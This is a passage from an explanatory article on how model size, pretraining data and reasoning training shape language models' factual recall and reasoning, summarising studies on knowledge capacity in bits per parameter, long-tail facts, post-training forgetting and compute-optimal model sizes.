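GPT-4.5's post-training changed as well. OpenAI described the model as a step forward in both pretraining and post-training, and said it had developed ways to train large models on data derived from smaller ones. Better pretraining data could also have contributed, and OpenAI did not publish a base-model score that would separate the effects of the two stages. tmychow compared GPT-4.5 with a trend based on eight Llama 3 models from Meta, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and found that it performed as well as its compute predicted or slightly better. A reader commented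 that post-training had improved between model generations and become more focused on the tests, so a model could stay on such a trend for reasons other than compute.

### Small models that reason well

o3-mini scored 87% on AIME and 15% on SimpleQA, and OpenAI's other small reasoning models have similar profiles. These figures are from *simple-evals*; MATH is a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

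| | Reasoning training | MATH | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | no | 70.2% | 9.5% |
| o1-mini | yes | 90.0% | 7.6% |
| o3-mini | yes | 97.3% | 13.4% |
| o4-mini | yes | 97.5% | 20.2% |
| o3 | yes | 97.8% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 87.1% | 62.5% |

OpenAI used a newer set of 500 similar problems for the reasoning models, so small differences in the MATH column mean little. o4-mini and o3 score about the same in mathematics, but o4-mini scores 29 points lower on SimpleQA, a gap too large to dismiss. o4-mini also did worse on a test of facts about people in the models' system card, OpenAI's report on safety tests. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI said it expected this because "smaller models have less world knowledge".

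Distillation, in which a small model trains on a larger model's answers, may partly explain such profiles. DeepSeek used R1 to generate 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned several small open models on them. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters, and its base was already specialised in mathematics. It scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score, but 33.8% on GPQA, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME. DeepSeek trained another model from a base of the same size by reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 47.0%. A small model's mathematics score can therefore depend heavily on the pretraining of a much larger one. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained its small models, so we can't infer from their scores what reasoning training alone would have achieved at that size.

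DeepSeek's next generation allows a better comparison of sizes, because the company pretrained both models on almost the same amount of text. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active) and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, while V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters (13 billion active) and was pretrained on 32 trillion tokens. Both then went through the same kind of post-training, in which DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model.

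With a larger thinking budget, Flash achieved results comparable to Pro's on reasoning tests, but it still scored lower on knowledge tests, which DeepSeek attributed to its smaller size. But size is not the only factor. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later base model that uses far fewer active parameters than V4-Pro but has comparable world knowledge, after training on more varied data, not all of it text.

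### Why the two stages are not independent

All these comparisons treat the effects of pretraining and reasoning training as separate and additive. The main objection is that reasoning training can only build on what pretraining has produced, so part of R1's 40-point gain on AIME is due to the base model.

DeepSeek's own experiments support this. It first tried reinforcement learning on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The same method worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

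Pretraining data seems to matter as well as size, because a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did improve with reinforcement learning, scoring 22.3% on AIME 2024 compared with 7.9% for the conventionally post-trained version. V3-Base had also seen plenty of mathematics and code in pretraining, which DeepSeek says helped it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

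Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested the dependence directly, using chess because they could control everything the models learned from. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from a 54-billion-token collection. They fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing one, then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

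A model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts games it has not seen, turned out to be a good predictor of how many puzzles it would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The researchers described the improvement during reinforcement learning with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

R(C) = R₀ + B(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R is the resulting score, and R₀ is the score at a reference amount C₀. Each tenfold increase in C adds B to the score. B grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, so models with longer pretraining both started higher and improved faster. Suppose B is 5 points for a briefly pretrained model and 8 for one with longer pretraining. A hundredfold increase in C would add 10 points to the first model's score and 16 to the second's. This relationship between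 C and R holds only while scores are still rising.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made before, though it also reinforced wrong moves. It steadily increased the share of puzzles that models solved in one attempt. But when the researchers gave the larger models 16 attempts per puzzle and counted any success, reinforcement learning barely changed the score and occasionally lowered it, while more pretraining often raised it. Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning therefore came from making models choose more reliably among answers they could already produce.

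Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics. They pretrained versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. The versions with more pretraining again improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher afterward. The study is good evidence that reasoning gains depend on pretraining, although these models are tiny by current standards. Neither experiment tested recall of facts, so the results don't show whether reasoning training can add knowledge.

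The objection changes how to interpret the DeepSeek comparison but doesn't overturn it. V3 and R1 had the same base, so any help it gave was available for both mathematical and factual questions. Post-training still removed two-thirds of the errors in mathematics but only 7% of those on SimpleQA. However, the comparison can't show how much of R1's AIME score came from pretraining and how much came from reasoning training.

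### Facts that models stop producing

A small change in an average can also hide larger changes in both directions. R1's five-point gain on SimpleQA might mean that it learned to answer 5% of the questions and lost none, or that it gained 12% and lost 7%. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) measured gains and losses separately by comparing answers to each question before and after a stage of training. They did this for nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 subsets of 12 public tests. They counted a question as forgotten if the model got it right before and wrong afterwards, and as backward transfer if it got it wrong before and right afterwards.

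Guessing produces such changes even when knowledge stays the same. If a model knows the answer or else picks at random among k options, the expected rate of forgetting from luck alone is

F = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

where a is accuracy before training and b accuracy afterwards. The first factor is the share of questions that the earlier model got right by luck, and the second is the share that the later model got wrong. Two models that guess at random on every four-option question would show about 19% forgetting although neither knew anything. Harmon and colleagues subtracted this amount from what they observed, and made the same correction for gains.

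Reasoning training from a base model brought large gains in mathematics and logic, usually with little forgetting. The exceptions were knowledge, with moderate forgetting (the researchers' term for 10% to 20% of questions), and culture, with high forgetting. Ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused similar losses and smaller gains, so the losses are not specific to reasoning training. Larger models generally forgot less. When reasoning training started from an instruction-tuned model and used little data, little changed outside mathematics. With large amounts of data, the results varied from model to model, and no single factor explained them.

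The losses are real changes in what the models answered, but some had little to do with factual knowledge. One group of models, trained heavily on programming problems, answered multiple-choice questions with a number from the options instead of the letter the test expected. Another model drifted into unrelated text in several languages. The researchers tried to recover misplaced answers by using a language model as the grader. They also caution that a model may still store a "forgotten" answer but no longer produce it under the new conditions. Many of the gains, they add, likewise reflect easier access to existing knowledge.

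## How much factual knowledge can a model's parameters store?

In comparisons so far, larger models have usually recalled more facts than smaller ones. Limited storage could explain this. A model has a finite number of parameters, each parameter can hold only so much information, and better training cannot reduce the space needed for facts that follow no pattern. Researchers have measured the limit by training small models on invented data, because they know exactly how much information that data contains.

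### Counting facts in bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Choosing among n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a founding year that could be any of 500. Storing that fact takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, and it cannot be compressed further.

To see why, suppose that N museums have founding years picked independently at random. There are 500^N possible lists of years. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings, and each setting produces one list of answers. If the model is to be able to learn any of the lists, it needs at least as many settings as there are lists:

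2^(bP) ≥ 500^N, and therefore bP ≥ N log₂ 500 ≈ 9N

A model doesn't have to store the answers to sums because it can work them out. Many real facts are partly predictable. For example, museums opened more often in some periods than in others, so a model that has learned this pattern needs somewhat fewer than 9 bits to store each opening year.

Partial knowledge also counts. If a model assigns probability p to the correct year, it still lacks log₂(1/p) bits. Before training, p is 1/500 and the model lacks all 9 bits. Once it has narrowed the choice to two equally likely years, it lacks one bit and has stored the other 8.

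### Measuring capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies for up to 20 million people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists, which included 300 universities and 263 employers. These lists and the choice of pronoun allow about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations, or 47.6 bits per person, plus a few bits for the name. They wrote the facts out in English sentences with varied wording and trained models from scratch on only those sentences.

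When the models saw each fact 1,000 times, the best stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether they were deep and narrow or shallow and wide. With 100 exposures per fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large body of web text might expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times and to a village's founding date once.

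The models could also use the stored facts. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about most of the other half. This required training on biographies with varied wording. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li had found that models trained on a single fixed version of each biography could recite it but answered almost no questions about it.

Capacity depended much more on total parameters than on active ones. After 1,000 exposures, a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as a mixture-of-experts model that used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Rounding the parameters from 16 bits to 8 after training barely changed capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

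In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, so every token carried 11 bits and there was no pattern to learn. They then increased the number of strings until the models stopped storing more. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit ones, so doubling the precision increased storage by only about 9%.

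The two measures count different things. In a random string, every token counts as information, so any improvement in predicting one adds to the total. In the biographies, only the names and facts count, although the model also needs parameters to handle English sentences and connect each name to the right facts. This difference probably explains much of the gap, and it makes 2 bits the better guide to factual knowledge. Training time may also matter. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so a model trained on a million strings would see each one about 2,000 times.

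The exact figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small models that had to memorise random labels. Capacity still grew roughly linearly with the number of parameters, as in the other experiments.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) challenge this linear relationship. They trained models to memorise between 45 and 49,920 random facts perfectly, with careful tuning and up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The number of parameters needed grew much more slowly than the number of facts, but only when they left out the embedding table, which holds a separate row of parameters for each token. Every person or place in their data had its own token, so the table grew with the data and eventually made up 99% of the model. When they counted all parameters, storage levelled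 off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts, mostly from a commercial table of 10 million companies. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could reproduce with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity grew linearly with model size and also grew with the number of epochs, or passes through the data, until it levelled off at about 1,000 epochs. With fewer than about 35 epochs, the model they tested could hardly memorise any set of facts to that standard.

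They then repeated the size experiment with Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. Extrapolating the linear trend, they estimated that memorising all of it would take 100 epochs and 1,000 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table. That is about 67 parameters per fact. Their largest model had only about 308 million such parameters, so the estimate assumes that the trend holds for models about 3,000 times larger.

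### The limit for a 70-billion-parameter model

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could store

70 × 10⁹ × 2 = 140 × 10⁹ bits

or 17.5 gigabytes. This would be enough for 15.6 billion founding years at 9 bits each, or 2.9 billion of the invented biographies if names cost nothing. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, a tenth of this capacity.

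Filling the model would require an impractical amount of text. A biography in Allen-Zhu and Li's format is about 70 tokens long, so showing the model 2.9 billion of them 1,000 times each would take about 200 trillion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro, a much larger model, on 33 trillion. Real pretraining text also contains much besides facts worth storing, and most facts in it appear far fewer than 1,000 times.

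The number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact varies, however. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes models trained on sequences whose frequencies fell steeply from the most common to the rarest. The models learned the rarer sequences later in training and after fewer exposures. In the 12-layer models, a sequence ten times further down the frequency ranking needed about a fifth as many exposures. Experiments in which every fact is equally common may therefore overstate how many exposures a rare fact needs late in training.

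Other text competes for the same parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by making useful biographies only an eighth of the training text. The rest described 100 million other people, most of whom the model never saw even once. The table converts their results into approximate bits per parameter for the useful biographies:

| Exposures per useful biography | Useful biographies only | Seven-eighths other biographies |
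|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 300 | – | 0.33 |
| 600 | – | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 |

Filler that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm, so the damage came from the filler's variety, not just its volume. Starting each useful biography with a special token, much as a web page might begin with its site's name, cut the capacity loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

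Too much ordinary web text in the training mix can keep a model from learning facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with educational web pages. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after training on each about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when the biographies' share exceeded 30%. Larger models could learn from smaller shares.

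Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited space in the model's parameters. Training reduces the average error in predicting text, and a small model can reduce that error more by storing common patterns in web pages than by storing rare facts about individuals. Facts become worth storing once they are common enough or the model has spare capacity. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, although many of its facts also appear elsewhere on the web.

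Models also use space inefficiently. Lu and colleagues found that learning a fact in both directions, from company to manager and from manager to company, took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. Later training can also erase earlier facts. A small model that could name 76% of a set of book authors could name none of them after further training on company locations. Pretraining mixes its material more evenly, but a model could still forget a fact that appears only in an early part of the text.

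Training a model on more facts than it can hold may reduce the number it learns. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, 2026) reports that accuracy then falls below what the model's capacity would allow, especially if some facts are much more common than others. It also reports that removing some of the training data let a small model match the factual accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, ten times its size, that had trained on all the data. So part of the shortfall comes from the choice of data, not the number of parameters.

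### Common facts and rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how recall of a fact depends on how often it appears in real pretraining text. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace.

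They then compared the counts with the accuracy of BLOOM, a family of open models with up to 176 billion parameters. The largest model correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. At 2 bits per parameter, it should have had room for at least 25 times the knowledge that Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to English Wikipedia and textbooks, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain its failures on rare facts.

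The document counts are rough. Of 300 sampled documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. People who could read the relevant passage did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves.

To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on those that had had few, because the first model had seldom answered those correctly either. The second model was also trained on 30% less text, which alone would have lowered its accuracy slightly.

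Larger models did better at every frequency. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest (560 million parameters). On questions with fewer than 100, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). Extending that trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong specialised system.

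That estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters is more than five million times the size of the largest model tested, and the paper's introduction gives a much lower figure, 10¹⁵. The larger estimate is better evidence of how slowly BLOOM improved on rare facts than of the size any future model will need. It also assumes that developers would keep the same data and training methods.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, repeated the comparison with newer models and combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. A checking service, which Smith co-founded and which agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings, compared the references with real publications. Each model then received a score between 0 and 1 on each topic for accuracy and relevance.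 For 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. In this formula, a tenfold increase in parameters helps as much as a roughly 1,600-fold increase in scholarly works on the topic. New papers on a topic mostly add new facts to remember instead of repeating old ones, so this doesn't show that repetition has little effect.

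Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The real references that Llama 3.1 gave had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. But even DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout, a topic with 32 publications, compared with 0.90 on climate change. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic. That is far below Kandpal and colleagues' figure, but the two tests measure different things and both estimates extrapolate well beyond the data.

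### Why linear storage gives logarithmic scores

Even if storage grows in proportion to parameters, scores rise much more slowly, because small models first learn the facts that come up most often. Each further increase in size adds rarer facts, which are needed for fewer questions.

Suppose there are M facts in the world, ranked from the commonest to the rarest, and their frequencies follow Zipf's law. The fact at rank r then appears in proportion to 1/r, so the tenth fact is a tenth as common as the first. Suppose also that a model stores exactly the K commonest facts and that test questions ask about each fact in proportion to its frequency. The model's score is the share of all appearances that belong to the facts it has stored:

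score = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) ≈ ln K / ln M

The last step uses the fact that the sum of 1/r up to K is close to ln K when K is large. With linear capacity, K = cP, where P is the number of parameters and c is the number of facts stored per parameter. The score becomes

score ≈ (ln P + ln c) / ln M

With M = 10⁹, a model with ten times as many parameters stores ten times as many facts, which raises its score by ln 10 / ln 10⁹ = 1/9, or about 11 points. Going from 1 million facts to 10 million requires 9 million new ones. The next 11 points require 90 million, and the 11 after that require 900 million. Increasing c has the same effect as increasing P, so better data or more exposures can raise the score without a larger model, though training on extra text uses compute that could have gone toward more parameters.

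The result depends heavily on which facts the test asks about. If the questions instead treat every fact as equally likely, the score is simply K/M and rises in proportion to storage. The exact shape of the frequency distribution matters too. Smith and colleagues measured how quickly frequency falls with rank among scholarly concepts and found that it was closer to 1/r^1.23 than to 1/r. The table shows what each assumption implies when M is 10⁹:

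| Facts stored | Questions follow frequency (1/r) | Questions follow frequency (1/r^1.23) | Every fact equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 67% | 97% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 78% | 98.6% | 1% |
| 100 million | 89% | 99.5% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the steeper distribution, a model that stores a thousandth of all facts answers 97% of questions, and a tenfold increase in storage adds less than two points. These figures describe an ideal case, because real models don't learn facts in strict order of frequency. When test writers choose obscure facts, scores are closer to those in the last column, which start near zero and improve mostly once models can store a large share of the rarest facts.

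## Do knowledge and reasoning call for different mixes of parameters and data?

A model needs parameters to store facts and repeated exposure to text to learn them. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can increase one only by reducing the other. If recall and reasoning do best at different ratios of parameters to data, models trained with the same compute could have different strengths, and compute alone would not predict a knowledge score.

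### Finding the best size for a budget

The standard experiment is to train models of different sizes with the same compute. With 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a model with 100 million parameters can train on 10 billion tokens, and one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion. Plotting error against size gives a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models have too little capacity and the largest are trained on too little text. The lowest point of the curve marks the best size for that budget.

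Researchers usually measure loss instead of accuracy. On a set of questions, loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, so it can fall while the model still gets most questions wrong. A common formula for it, from the Chinchilla work, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of having too little text. Substituting D = C/(6N) and finding the minimum gives

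N_best = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

If having too few parameters hurts a skill more, its A is larger, and so is the best model size for it. If α and β are both 0.5, doubling A doubles the best number of parameters and halves the best number of tokens.

### Factual questions and code

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment separately for factual questions and code. They used nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. The formula above fitted their test results poorly, so they fitted a parabola to the results at each budget and then a curve through the lowest points of the nine parabolas. They compared the results with the best model sizes for general text, which the developers of Meta's Llama 3 had calculated.

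The researchers formed their hypotheses on nine of the 19 datasets and checked them on the other ten. On every set of factual questions, the best model was larger than the best model for general text and was trained on fewer tokens. On every set of code, the best model was smaller and was trained on more tokens. The difference for factual questions was greatest at the lower compute budgets.

The check is more convincing for code than for facts, because the factual questions in both groups came from the same four collections, including MMLU with its reasoning subjects removed. The researchers chose code as a stand-in for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define, and they acknowledge that other kinds of reasoning may behave differently. Predicting the next lines of a program also depends on remembering the names and conventions of software libraries, so code is not a pure test of reasoning.

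### The effect of the data mix

The training mix could have caused the difference. About 58% of it was text rich in facts and 20% was code, so a model may have needed more tokens just to see enough code. Roberts and colleagues tested this at their smallest budget by varying the share of code from 11% to over 80% and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%. They trained 16 models on each new mix.

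The data mix explained part of the difference. The best model size for code rose with the share of code in the mix, and the best size for factual questions rose with the share of factual text. But at equal shares of relevant text, factual questions still needed more parameters than code, and their best size rose faster as the share grew. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, which would fit the limit on bits per parameter. The evidence is noisier for facts, partly because factual text is harder to identify than code.

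Developers usually choose a model's size by its loss on a sample of general text, so the choice of sample also affects which size looks best. With some training mixes, the best size differed by almost 50% depending on whether the sample consisted of web pages or code. With the original mix, the difference was over 30% at the smallest compute budget and still over 10% at the three largest.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found the best ratio less sensitive to data. It stayed around 10 to 12 tokens per parameter with every method of selecting training text. Making a model 50% larger at a fixed compute budget cuts that ratio by more than half, so a shift that large should have been visible. Those selection methods may have changed the balance between facts and code less than Roberts and colleagues did.

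### Adding parameters without adding computation

In a dense model, adding parameters also adds computation for each token, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps. Mixture-of-experts models can separate the two effects. Each layer has many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so adding experts increases the number of parameters but leaves the computation per token almost unchanged.

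*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones on two artificial tasks. In the first, models memorised phone books of 100,000 to 3 million entries. The largest book a model could recall with over 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, however few were active. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many.

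The second task was to find the shortest path between two points in networks the models had not seen before. Adding experts helped little, but widening the layers, which increases active parameters, helped consistently. The researchers also proved that a one-layer model that is too narrow cannot solve a related path problem, however many experts it has.

They then trained models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary or mathematical text. On five tests of world knowledge, models with the same total number of parameters did about equally well. On tests of common sense and mathematics, dense models beat mixture-of-experts models of the same total size. The dense models did more computation per token, so this is evidence that reasoning needs computation that extra storage can't replace. It doesn't show that mixture-of-experts models reason badly for the amount of computation they use.

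*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa et al., 2025) followed this up with models that had between 8 and 256 experts per layer. All the models trained on 125 billion tokens, so adding experts lowered the number of tokens per parameter. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, kept rising. But scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter and then fell, even though the models were still getting better at predicting their training text.

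Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised the mathematics scores but did not remove this decline, and neither did taking the most common of 128 answers. Reasoning training therefore did not make up for a poor balance in pretraining, at least at this scale. Nakamura and colleagues saw a similar pattern in programming. They caution that the best number of experts might be higher with more training text.

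The opposite experiment adds computation without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes small models that pass each token through the same layers four times and store about 2 bits per parameter, the same as models that use the layers once. *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025) reports on models with up to 4.7 billion parameters that process up to eight versions of the input in parallel. It concludes that parameters mainly affect memorisation and computation mainly affects reasoning, but it infers this from how well the models predicted two collections of text, one of them mostly code.

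Storage and reasoning are not completely separate, however. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026) replaced some of the experts in a 27-billion-parameter model with a large table indexed by the last few tokens of text, keeping total parameters and training compute the same. The MMLU score rose by 3.4 points, as one might expect from better storage, but scores also rose by 5.0 points on BBH, a set of difficult puzzles in logic and language, and by 2.4 on a mathematics test. Cheng and colleagues explain that the early layers no longer had to piece together common names and phrases, which left more of the network for reasoning.

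### Removing parameters

If facts take up more of a model's parameters than other abilities, shrinking the model should damage recall first. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, tested this by pruning six models with up to 33 billion parameters. Their method deletes parameters and adjusts the rest to keep each layer's output close to the original. The table shows how much they could delete before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value:

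| Task | Parameters removed |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, closed-book | 30% |
| Web questions, closed-book | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a relevant passage | 50% |
| Natural Questions with a relevant passage | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that contradicts the real answer | 70% |
| Inferring a rule from 32 examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

The contradictory passages are the cleanest test of reading, because a model that answers from memory gets those questions wrong. Pruning might damage recall for reasons specific to that method, so Jin and colleagues also compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained separately on the same amount of text. Closed-book accuracy was more than 5% lower at 13 billion parameters than at 30 billion. With a relevant passage in the prompt, a model with 6.7 billion parameters scored within 5% of the largest.

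These results support the view that recall is unusually sensitive to model size. They are weaker evidence about reasoning, because copying an answer from a passage or inferring a simple rule is much easier than solving a competition problem.

### Which documents the answers depend on

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked at the training text instead of the parameters. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from their pretraining. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems, and estimated how much the probability of each answer would have changed if a given document had had more or less weight in training.

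For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematics problems, it appeared there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, although some of the answers were elsewhere in the sample.

The most influential documents for mathematics usually showed a method. For the larger model, pages with the formula for the slope of a line through two points, or a program to compute it, ranked among the 100 most influential documents for all 20 slope problems. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence the others, whereas each factual question mostly depended on its own documents. Pages from the question-and-answer network StackExchange were ten times as common among the most influential documents for mathematics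 as in the overall sample.

This may explain why the best sizes differ. A model can use one method for any number of problems, but it has to store each unrelated fact separately. Ruis and colleagues did not vary size or training length, though, so their study can't confirm that explanation. They also sampled only a small part of the pretraining text. They acknowledge that rare documents outside the sample could matter for reasoning, but consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

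### Tests on more and larger models

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, confirmed that code needs more text per parameter than ordinary language. They trained 117 models with up to 3.8 billion parameters and used the results to predict the best size at a larger budget of 5.36 × 10²¹ FLOP. Three further models tested the prediction:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss on code |
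|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 20 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 150 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 424 | 0.2585 |

The middle model did best, as predicted. But the largest had 2.8 times as many parameters and its loss was only 1.2% higher, so even a large error in size had little effect on loss. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports that these curves become even flatter as compute grows.

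Luo and colleagues fitted the formula given earlier to their results and found an α of 0.485 and a β of 0.298. With those values, a tenfold increase in compute calls for about 2.4 times as many parameters and 4.2 times as many tokens, whereas the Chinchilla rule for ordinary text increases both by about 3.2 times. Code models still benefited greatly from size, more than language models did.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) covers much larger models by analysing published scores for 285 of them. It estimates how much each skill improves with the logarithm of parameters and of training tokens:

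| Test | Effect of parameters | Effect of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| BBH (logic and language puzzles) | 0.66 | 0.45 |

The result for mathematics agrees with Roberts and colleagues. The other two results are harder to interpret, because neither test is mainly about recalling facts, and BBH is usually considered a reasoning test. The standard errors for BBH are 0.11 and 0.15, so the apparently larger effect of parameters on its scores could be chance. Newer models tend to be trained on more tokens and better mathematical data, which may exaggerate the effect of tokens on MATH.

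*AI Cartography* (2026) reached a different result for BBH. After controlling for general capability, it found that model size still had a strong effect on scores in knowledge-heavy tests but almost none on BBH or GPQA scores. General capability rises with size, however, so larger models may still be better at reasoning. *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) found that larger models consistently scored higher on reasoning tests than smaller models from the same family.

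### Choosing a model size

A developer who wants a model to answer factual questions without search has reason to make it larger than the general-text rule suggests, even if that means training it on less text. For a coding model, the evidence favours a smaller model and more text. A mixture-of-experts design is a partial compromise because it adds storage with little extra computation, but it still needs enough active parameters and enough text to reason well.

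The best model sizes apply to a fixed compute budget, and a larger model may still fail to learn a rare fact it sees only once, so these results don't show that facts can be learned from little text. The experiments also don't give an exact ratio of parameters to data for a frontier model. The largest budget in the study by Roberts and colleagues was about a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute, and their test of the data mix used 1/500 of that budget.

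The cost of using a model can outweigh these differences. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) included the cost of generating several answers to each question. The best choice became a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model can make more attempts for the same money. But they counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct. That suits programming, where a developer can test each attempt. It suits factual questions less well when the user cannot tell which answer is right, for example when a model gives ten different founding years for a museum.

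## Can newer models hold more facts in the same number of parameters?

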